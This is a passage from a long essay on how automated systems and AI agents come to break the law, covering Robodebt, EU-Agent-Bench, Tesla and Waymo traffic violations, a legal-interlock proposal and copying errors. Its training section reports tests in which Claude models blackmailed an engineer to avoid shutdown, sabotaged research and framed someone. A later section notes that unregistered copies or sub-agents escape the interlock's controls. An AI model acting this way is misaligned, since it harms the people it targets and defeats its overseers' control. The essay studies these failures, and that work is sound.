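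The mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the statute together. Its law student also asked how the code worked and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language designed for legislation, found the opposite arrangement in French government agencies, where lawyers write a specification in ordinary language and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. The paper proposes that lawyers and programmers work side by side on a single document containing both the legal text and the code.

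The lawyers helped more with the vague term. A student loan can be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which courts judge case by case. None of the teams without a lawyer recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, and two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers.

All six lawyers saw the ambiguity, and five resolved it by making the test stricter than the courts do. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a program can check an income against a number. But judges have cancelled the loans of people above that line. A collection agent with this rule might tell such a person that relief was impossible, and misstating a debt's legal status violates the debt-collection act.

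The participants did not notice these errors. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, while none of the six law students was. The teams had only an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that refine a product over many years. The conditions are closer to those at a charity or a small start-up, and such organisations will presumably write the rules for many agents.

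### Language models as translators

Developers can now ask a language model to translate law into executable rules. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, tested this against 95 decision models from the Dutch government's public website for environmental permits. A decision model is a set of linked tables that turns answers about a project into a legal result, such as whether the project needs a permit. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the relevant articles of the law and ran the decision models it generated on prepared test cases. On average, they gave the same result as the official models in 51–53% of cases.

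The score is poor because nearly half of the official models give a yes-or-no answer, which random guessing would match half the time. GPT-5.1 is old by now, and Graus had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so a current model may do much better.

One of the official models shows why even a high score could mislead. It determines whether someone who plans a wind turbine must notify the authorities. The duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, is not in a wind farm of three or more, and is not in the North Sea. These four yes-or-no conditions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and only one triggers the duty. A program that always answered "no duty" would be right for fifteen of the sixteen combinations but would give the wrong answer to everyone who has to notify.

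When Graus also gave GPT-5.1 the list of questions and possible results, the structural similarity between its models and the official ones rose by 37–54%. That list already contains a good deal of legal work, because someone had to decide which facts matter. A close resemblance did not guarantee the same outcomes, so a reviewer who only compares the two diagrams could approve a faulty model.

*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports more encouraging results, but on a different measure. Singhal and Breaux had GPT-4o convert 13 US state laws on data breaches into Python code. Nearly all the code ran, and it captured most of the laws' structure and cross-references correctly. They measured how faithfully the code represents the text, while Graus measured whether the code reached the right decision, which is what matters to a person who relies on it.

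### Robodebt

In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government got one of these decisions wrong for hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare. A person's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, up to a year. If the person did not supply old payslips to fill the gap, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

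The following figures are invented, and the benefit rules are simplified. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for ten fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives a benefit for the remaining sixteen fortnights of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. She earns nothing while she is claiming, so she correctly receives the full amount.

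Her employer reports $20,000 for the year, and the system spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights, or $769 each. This makes her appear to have earned $619 above the threshold in every fortnight she was unemployed. The system therefore calculates that she received about $310 too much in each of those sixteen fortnights, and it bills her for almost $5,000 that she does not owe.

The arithmetic is correct, and the average is accurate for someone with a steady wage. It is inaccurate for people whose earnings vary, and many people who claim benefits have casual work or spells of unemployment. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes before the scheme, but they reviewed only about 20,000 cases a year. After automation, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week.

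When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The scheme applied a bad default for missing data to everyone, which looks like a clear example of a starting fault. But innocent error explains only part of it, because the Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 found that officials had disregarded legal warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Tribunal members later rejected debts based on averaging, and the department neither appealed nor stopped. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice reached the same conclusion, and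 the department never had it finalised.

Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to save money. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call the scheme a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. The program had no intentions. Some of the people who built it may have believed it was lawful, but others had been told that it probably wasn't. For software like this, a more accurate translation of the statute into code would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it.

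### Legal constraints that come from training

In all these cases somebody wrote a rule. Much of an AI agent's behaviour comes from training instead, and its legal constraints may be learned habits that nobody wrote as code. For example, Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. Faults in the first version of such a model usually arise in situations that its training did not prepare it for.

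*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces one such gap. Anthropic had tested its models on fictional dilemmas in which an agent could protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers concluded that nearly all the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. The models had learned how to answer a harmful request, but had little practice at behaving well while using tools such as email on their own.

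The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning about why to decline, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

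The researchers then tried a less direct set of examples, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice without having to act or use tools. Training on these examples also reduced misconduct to about 1%, using less than a twentieth as much text. The model also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test had not improved results on separate audits.

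Released models showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and Claude Opus 4.5 with the newer methods. The two models differed little on that test, where Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also helped, although neither was about blackmail. In one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These gains lasted through the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples of correct behaviour, but say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

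It is less clear how far this helps with ordinary law, because most breaches are not as conspicuous as blackmail. Opus 4.5 scored zero on these dilemmas, yet its good character did not make it check for copyright in Copyright-Bench, where it often chose copyrighted pictures when nobody mentioned the issue. A model can also reason well about honesty without knowing when the law allows a debt collector to phone.

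Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the argument for training on law as well as ethics. Law comes from a limited set of recognised sources and is usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This is persuasive for the debt collector's hours, which nobody could work out from ethics alone, but less so for "undue hardship", where the trainers would have to settle the same question that the law students could not.

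By December, Anthropic's researchers sounded less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended values, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the May results, which came mainly from three kinds of dilemma and from older, mostly smaller models. But Anthropic had used the new methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, presumably including Mythos 5, which attacked a stranger's software project in July.

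In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reported that Claude, working by itself, trained other models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of misconduct, including privacy violations. Claude found a fix for all ten. However, because the training was aimed at those tests, the better scores are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere.

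### Faults in rules and faults in habits

A written rule tends to fail at an exception, and someone who looks for the failure can find it. The counter that resets on Monday is one line of code. A lawyer who knows the regulation could spot the error in a minute, and a programmer could correct it in every future copy. Getting someone to look is harder, because companies often keep such code secret. Even the teams in the bankruptcy study, who had their own code in front of them, missed the errors.

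A trained habit isn't written down in a line of code. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage a rival's research when the test gave it a name other than Claude. No developer would have written a rule that applies only to agents called Claude, but the training had produced something like one. A company that gives its agent a new name could unknowingly make it more likely to misbehave.

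A lawyer could read and approve every training example and still not know what the model would do in a case that none of them covered. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The two models learned different values from those examples.

Habits do have the great advantage of coping with exceptions nobody listed. If a debtor tells the agent on the phone that she has just come off a night shift, a capable model can work out that this is a bad time to call and that the next morning will be too. The code with the fixed hours would let the agent call again at 10 a.m.

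For the collection agent, it makes sense to combine the model with code outside it. The code can block any call outside the legal hours or above the weekly limit, whatever the model decides, and the model can handle what the debtor says. The developer should also give the model a way to record the debtor's request, so that the code enforces it from then on. The model will still fail to recognize some remarks as requests. Nobody can list those remarks by inspecting the model, so the developer has to test a great many conversations to see which go wrong.

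## Operating under several legal systems: applying the wrong law or an outdated one

Suppose the collection agent works well in New York, and the company wants to use it in California and Germany too. The agent records its calls so that the company can settle disputes. New York law lets one party record a call without telling the other. In California, everyone on a confidential call has to consent, and in Germany, recording someone's private words without permission is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. A clone that keeps the New York setting will break the law in both places on its first day, even though the code has no bug and nobody has changed it.

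Before a program can comply with the law, it or its developer must determine where the act takes place, whose law governs it, which version of that law is in force, and what to do when two laws conflict. An employee in a local office can learn most of this from colleagues, but a cloned program starts with the assumptions built into the program it was copied from.

### Where an act happens and whose law governs it

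A phone call between two states can be subject to the laws of both. In a case the California Supreme Court decided in 2006, brokers in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them. Georgia allowed this, but the court held that California's law applied. It spared the firm damages for past calls, partly because the firm could reasonably have thought that Georgia's law governed them. A developer who checks only the law of the place where the agent runs would make the same mistake, and a court would probably be less lenient now that the ruling has settled which law applies to such calls.

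The server's location rarely settles which country's law applies, though it is an easy default because the program can always find it out. The EU's data protection law covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The owner's country can matter too. An American company must generally obey American sanctions, even if its agent runs on a German server and sells to a buyer in Dubai.

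Sometimes the legal outcome depends on the user's country. *CrossLex* (2026), a test of AI models' legal reasoning, gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In California, such a contract usually stands unless the teenager cancels it. In Germany, it usually has no effect until a parent approves, with an exception for purchases from pocket money. An agent that sells memberships on the same terms in both places would try to collect money that a German teenager may not owe.

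Which law applies depends on the date as well as the place. The American limit of seven calls in seven days about one debt took effect on 30 November 2021. Before then, an agent that made ten such calls a week exceeded no fixed federal limit. If nobody updated it, it would have been presumed to break the law from the first week of December. Anyone who later investigates a call from October 2021 needs the old rule, so deleting it from the program would also be a mistake.

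When two laws differ, developers can often follow the stricter one. If the collection agent always asks before it records, it satisfies the laws of New York, California and Germany. But this doesn't work when one law requires what another forbids. An American court can order a company to hand over emails stored in Ireland, while EU law restricts handing over personal data on a foreign court's order alone. Software that receives such an order should stop and pass it to a lawyer rather than choose which law to break.

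### What AI models do when the law depends on the place

A language model often has to guess which country a question is about. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the guess depends on the language of the question, and that it can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A question in Spanish about a rent increase could come from Madrid, Bogotá or Los Angeles. If the model assumes Spain, a tenant in Bogotá will get a good explanation of Spanish law, which doesn't apply to them.

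A model that knows which country's law applies may still not know that law. *Place Matters* (2025) points out that accuracy in one place is weak evidence of accuracy in another, because many laws vary locally. It proposes comparing places by having the model cite a specific provision and a person check the model's summary against the published text. Models often make errors even on American law, which researchers have studied most. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) cites earlier work that found invented or false content in more than half of answers on some tasks, and errors in 17–33% of answers from commercial research tools that look up sources.

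These studies test what models write, while *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do. Its 60 harmless requests, expanded to 600 by rewording, cover six areas of EU law: data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. An agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the settings it chooses when it calls a software function. In an invented example, an agent emailing customers about a sale might set the recipients to "everyone" or to "people who agreed to receive offers". A run counts as unlawful if even one setting is unlawful.

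The researchers gave each request to seven models ten times. These are the shares of runs that were lawful:

| Model | Lawful runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% |

The best and worst models are 17.2 points apart in the paper's results, though its text gives the gap as 27.4. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so the order of models with similar scores is unreliable. Larger models did not do better, at least in the Qwen family, where the smallest of the three scored highest.

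The researchers then added the text of the relevant EU articles to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply, but its results barely changed. In Copyright-Bench, one added instruction had helped every model, but the agents there had an easier job, since they only had to open a file and read a notice. In the EU test, the model had to work out which setting of which function would violate which article. Statutes don't mention software settings, and the model apparently couldn't make that connection reliably.

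The percentages are rough. In the worst area, agents called the necessary function in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers discarded the rest. The discarded trials would include any in which an agent paused to ask whether the customers had consented, so the true share of unlawful conduct may be lower. Each test also ended after the agent's first step, so the agent could not notice and correct a mistake. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested.

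Lichkovski and colleagues placed the agent in an EU organisation in every scenario and did not run the same requests under another country's rules. The failures could therefore come from American habits, from ignorance of EU law, or from never considering the law at all. *CrossLex* is better suited to distinguishing these causes because it gives a model the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law in five legal fields, but it tests the model's legal conclusions rather than its actions.

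### Tesla's driving software in China

Driving shows more clearly what happens when software moves to another country, because traffic rules vary and cameras catch many breaches. Tesla began offering its driver-assistance system, sold elsewhere as Full Self-Driving, on Chinese city streets on 25 February 2025. A month earlier, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors that bus lanes were one of the company's biggest challenges there. According to *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025), Musk explained that cars may use the lanes only at certain hours and get an automatic ticket at other times.

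Restrictions in two countries had made the preparation harder. China did not let Tesla send video from its cars out of the country, and the US government did not let Tesla train the system in China. Tesla could obey both by doing without that footage, so it trained the system on internet videos of Chinese streets instead. Fidelity's *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* reports that Tesla has two million cars in China, so the company gave up a great deal of local footage.

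On 26 February, car blogger Chen Zhen posted a video of a night drive in Beijing using a driver-assistance system. He received seven fines for the drive. Zhu's *One night in Beijing* lists violations for driving in bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight from turn-only lanes. The system requires a driver to supervise it, so Chen was liable for the fines.

Some of these violations look like American driving rules carried over to China. In California, a driver who turns right across a bicycle lane is supposed to move into the lane before the turn. In much of the United States, a single solid white line discourages changing lanes but doesn't forbid it. A car that had learned these habits would be fined in Beijing for driving that is correct or at least tolerated in California. Electrek blamed a poor understanding of local rules, including the ban on using bicycle lanes for turns.

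But CarScoops reported that the car repeatedly mistook bicycle lanes for turning lanes, a perception failure that teaching it Chinese law would not fix. The fine is the same in either case, so one would need the car's records to tell which explanation is right. If the software labelled the lane correctly, it had the wrong rule, but if it labelled it as a turning lane, the rule may have been correct. Without the records, it helps to ask whether the act would have been lawful in the car's home country. Going straight on from a turn-only lane is an offence in both countries, so the car more likely missed the arrow on the road.

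The Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi compared Tesla's Model Y with two Chinese cars, the Li Auto L7 and the AITO M9. The Tesla committed 34 violations and the other two committed 14 each. The difference is what one would expect if local training data helps, but this was only one test, and 14 violations is still a lot for cars designed in China.

A year later, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that owners were still getting tickets for entering bicycle lanes, straddling lanes and running red lights. Foreign law can't explain the red lights. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by the same system in the United States, including running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that 2.9 million cars had the software.

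### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals are turned off. The software in Waymo's driverless taxis already included this rule, but some taxis stopped and then drove on. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to an update released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. The software also had a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, it sometimes treated a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arm.

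Both rules were reasonable, and the car had usually recognised the bus, but it lacked the right order of priority between the rules. A program that follows two countries' laws can fail in the same way if nobody has decided which law takes priority.

According to the filing, all 3,067 vehicles had the defect. Waymo linked it to no collisions and to 12 citations, issued between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which makes about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The real number of breaches was higher, since the police don't see them all. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email of 24 November, mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

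On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, also reports that five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. The software seems to have had the right rule and priorities, but a person gave it false information.

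The violations had a second cause, so the correction did not end them. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

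Later that month Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice in one day. One recall followed 11 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official description of cars "improperly recognizing" the closed lanes, so this was at least partly a perception failure. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and three days later three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. The cause of that failure is less clear, since a car might misread the gesture or give a green light priority over the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a solution.

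Waymo dealt with the closed-lane problem by taking its cars off freeways. Restricting where the cars drive is a crude remedy but a good one for software with thousands of copies, because it works even before anyone understands the fault. It also helps with differences between local laws. Waymo opens new areas one at a time, so its staff have a chance to read the local rules before cars arrive. Musk's plan for a system that can drive on any city street would scale much faster, but the company would have to add a step for reading those rules. Restricting the area doesn't prevent problems from later updates, though. The school-bus fault appeared in places where Waymo was already operating.

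### How quickly rules go out of date

Suppose a company has checked its agent against the law of 50 jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction has a 5% chance of changing a relevant rule in a given year. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 50 leave their relevant rules unchanged that year is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one change is therefore about 92%.

The chance depends heavily on how many places the agent works in:

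| Jurisdictions | 1% yearly chance each | 5% yearly chance each | 10% yearly chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

The 5% is an assumption, and it is probably too low for many agents. If an agent relies on 20 separate rules in each country and each rule has a 5% chance of changing, a single country has a 64% chance of at least one change. But changes are not independent, since an EU regulation can alter the law of 27 countries on one day. This makes a year with no changes more likely, but it also means that when changes do occur, there can be many more of them at once.

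How much of the agent's law is out of date at any time depends on how often lawyers review it. If each of 50 jurisdictions has a 5% chance of changing its rules in a given year, the company should expect two or three changes a year. After three years without a review, about seven of the 50 will have changed. With yearly reviews, a change goes unnoticed for six months on average, so about one jurisdiction is out of date at any time. With monthly reviews, the average falls to about 0.1.

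A review helps only if the result reaches every copy. A company can update its own clones overnight, but a customer who installed one and turned off updates still has a copy that follows the old law. Rules that a model learned in training are harder to replace, and agents sometimes keep following a learned rule after the law has changed.

### Checking the law before each act

Blycha and colleagues propose to remove the wait between reviews. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, software would check each of an agent's actions against the law in force at that moment. The company would register the agent and attach a machine-readable legal document to it. One clause lists the jurisdictions and kinds of activity in which the agent works, with references to the relevant laws.

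When the agent is about to act, a separate program called the legal interlock uses facts such as the other party's jurisdiction and the type of data involved to select the provisions that apply. It then gets their current version from an official register. If a provision exists as code, the interlock applies it mechanically. Otherwise, a designated person or AI model compares the act with the text. The interlock then allows the act, blocks it or refers it to a responsible person. If the collection agent were about to call a debtor in California, for example, the interlock would select the state's consent rule and could block the recording until the debtor agreed.

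The interlock also records which version of each provision it applied. Blycha and colleagues argue that this record needs two dates, because a legislature can change the law retrospectively. The first is the date for which the provision applied to the act, and the second identifies the version in force when the interlock ran its check. An investigator could then tell whether an agent broke the law or followed a law that has since changed.

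Some official registers do not yet give software a reliable way to check which law is in force. Australia's federal register lets software request legislation as it stood on a given date, and the United States offers something similar for federal regulations. Singapore publishes past versions online but has no published interface for software. A register may also show an amendment only after it has taken effect, and most give no machine-readable notice of amendments as they are made. An agent that checks the register before every action could therefore still apply an outdated version of the law. Governments have written few laws as code, mostly in pilot projects on subjects such as benefits and taxes.

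The interlock also needs correct facts to select and apply the law, which is a harder problem. If the company has only the old address of a debtor who has moved to another state, the interlock will retrieve the current law of the wrong state. In the Austin case of January 2026, a perfect copy of the Texas code would not have helped, because the car had received an incorrect report that the bus's signals were off. The EU test also raises doubts about using a model to compare an act with a statute, since Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly improved when given the relevant articles. A separate checker with no other task might do better, but someone would have to test it.

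Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The system is only as good as the drafting of its legal documents, they write, and poor drafting "can cause more harm than it prevents". If two parties' interlocks apply different versions of a shared contract, the system usually detects this only after the act. If a person approves referred acts without reading them, the system records the approval, but nothing stops the acts. Contracts between the parties may not help an outsider whom the agents harm, and Blycha and colleagues leave open how such contracts fit with the ordinary law of negligence.

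Software that copies itself is a particular difficulty because an unregistered copy could still deal with anyone outside the system, even though registered parties would refuse it for lack of valid credentials. The authors concede that an operator with the means and the motive can run agents outside the system, and that moving a software agent to an uncontrolled machine removes the technical restraints. If an agent creates a sub-agent outside the approved interface, the sub-agent also escapes the limits on its authority.

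Much of AULA's design is also unfinished. It does not yet specify how agents would prove their authority to each other, and the delay added by its checks has not been measured. The paper's claims that AULA prevents certain failures depend on a formal specification and an account of possible attacks, both of which are still to be done. Governments would have to extend their digital identity schemes to cover AI agents. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way, but the paper includes no results, so there is no evidence yet that the system reduces breaches.

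A company can adopt the simplest part of the idea without a registry by storing every rule with its jurisdiction, its start and end dates, and the date a lawyer last checked it. The agent then doesn't act if it can't establish where the other person is, or if the last check is too old. A debt collector will lose some lawful business this way, which is reasonable because a call can usually wait a day. A car in traffic can't stop as easily, so its operator has to decide before the journey which roads it may use.

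## Copying the program: corrupted, incomplete and lossy copies

Suppose the collection agent now follows the right law everywhere it works, and the company wants ten thousand copies of it. Computers copy files extremely well, so random errors seldom cause a faulty copy. More often, someone leaves out a file or a setting, or shrinks the program to fit a cheaper machine, and loses a legal constraint in the process.

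### Random errors

A program is a long string of ones and zeros, or bits. If a copying process gets each bit wrong with probability μ, independently of the others, a copy of L bits is perfect with probability (1−μ)^L. A one-gigabyte program has 8 billion bits. At an error rate of 10^-15, or one wrong bit in a million billion, the expected number of errors per copy is 8 × 10^9 × 10^-15 = 8 × 10^-6, so about 8 copies in a million contain an error. If a company makes ten thousand copies at that rate, there is a 92% chance that all of them are perfect.

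A single wrong bit can still matter. If the agent stores the last permitted hour for phone calls as the number 21, which is 10101 in binary, one flipped bit can turn it into 10111, or 23. That clone would phone people until 11 p.m. But this is one bit among 8 billion, and flipping most of the others would probably either have no visible effect or crash the program.

Checksums reduce the risk further. The sender's computer calculates a short number from all the bits in the file, and the receiver's computer repeats the calculation. If the numbers differ, the receiver's computer discards the copy and requests another. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the same number as the original, so the share of copies with an unnoticed error falls from 8 in a million to about 2 in a million billion. Error-correcting memory checks smaller pieces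 of data. It typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits, which is enough to repair any single wrong bit and to detect two.

A checksum proves only that a copy matches the file used to calculate the checksum. If that file was already wrong, every exact copy of it will still pass.

### Processors that miscalculate

These checks protect data in storage or moving between machines, but they do much less to protect calculations. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a brief error in a calculation can produce a wrong result and leave no other trace. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it often comes from a manufacturing defect in the processor.

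A faulty processor can also produce an incomplete copy. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Facebook, describes a program that unpacked compressed files. The processor wrongly calculated that some of the files had a size of zero, so the program skipped them, and their contents were missing from the result. Facebook had by then found hundreds of processors that corrupted data without reporting an error.

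Defective processors are uncommon, but large companies own many processors. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that Google was finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta (2025) put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured how often chips already known to be defective make mistakes. The median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks for a chip that runs continuously. As a very rough estimate, a company with 10,000 devices would have ten defective ones, which together would produce a wrong result every five days.

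Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of processors for months, so some of them are probably defective. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. They trained identical models side by side on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The models on the faulty machines learned to predict text about as well as those on the healthy machines but ended up with different weights. In later training, a few of the faulty machines produced sudden jumps in error, some of which ruined the model.

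Wrong results are rarely obvious. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in a data-centre chip and found that only about 1% of the silent errors gave an obviously invalid number, such as infinity. Xia and colleagues inserted errors into small models during training and found that the most conspicuous ones tended to fade. Errors in the step that determines which earlier words the model attends to were harder to notice and changed the finished model more. The researchers' remedy, which runs that step twice and compares the results, with lighter monitoring elsewhere, added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

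This research measured how well the models predict text, which is a poor guide to whether a damaged model would give a debtor false information. Hardware faults have no particular tendency to affect a model's compliance with the law, so they are probably a minor cause of breaches. However, a breach they did cause would be very hard to trace to them.

### When errors accumulate over generations

Errors that are negligible in one copy can build up when unchecked copies make further copies. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the conditions under which this destroys the original. He was thinking of molecules, but *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes his model as applying to anything that copies itself with errors, and biologists have used it to study viruses and cancer cells.

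Suppose an intact program makes σ copies in the time a damaged one makes one. Each of the σ copies is itself intact with probability (1−μ)^L. The intact version therefore keeps ahead of the damaged ones only if σ(1−μ)^L is greater than 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1−μ) is almost exactly −μ when μ is small, gives Eigen's error threshold:

L < ln σ / μ

If the program is longer than this, damaged versions crowd out the intact one even though the intact one copies itself faster. The table gives the longest program that can survive at three assumed error rates.

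| Errors per bit | Intact version copies 10% faster | Intact version copies 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 12 terabytes | 290 terabytes |
| 10^-12 | 12 gigabytes | 290 gigabytes |
| 10^-9 | 12 megabytes | 290 megabytes |

The intact version of a one-gigabyte program survives at the error rates in the first two rows but is lost at the third, 10^-9 per bit. At that rate, each copy has eight errors on average and only about one copy in 3,000 is perfect, so the intact version would have to copy itself about 3,000 times as fast as the damaged ones to survive.

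The formula is a simplification. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that Eigen's classic case has one best version and treats all the damaged ones as equally fit. Real damage varies in its effects. A copy that crashes makes no more copies, so it is less of a threat than one that runs almost normally.

The formula also implies that competition cannot preserve a legal constraint that has no effect on how fast the program is copied. A copy that has lost its limit on calling hours, for example, probably copies itself just as fast as before. For that part of the program σ is 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the maximum length that competition can preserve is also zero. The damage would accumulate slowly. If the constraint takes up one kilobyte and the error rate is 10^-9, about 8 copies in a million damage it in each generation, and after a thousand generations about 0.8% of the copies have a damaged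 constraint. Selection would speed this up if copies without the limit earned more and were therefore copied more.

Verifying copies with a checksum eliminates nearly all the damaged ones before they can copy themselves. Ordinary software for downloading and installing programs already does this. A self-copying program would be at risk of spreading damaged copies only if it used a cruder method, or if one of its variants had dropped the check to save time.

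### Knight Capital's eighth server

A file can also be copied perfectly and still be the wrong file. The best-documented case is Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

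Knight had a program, running on eight servers, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which broke Power Peg. Knight did not test the function after the change.

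In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

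From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and no one acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had lost its counter.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This left the old code on all eight, so the seven began to do what the eighth had been doing.

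In 45 minutes, the old function turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares nobody had ordered, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors paid too much or too little.

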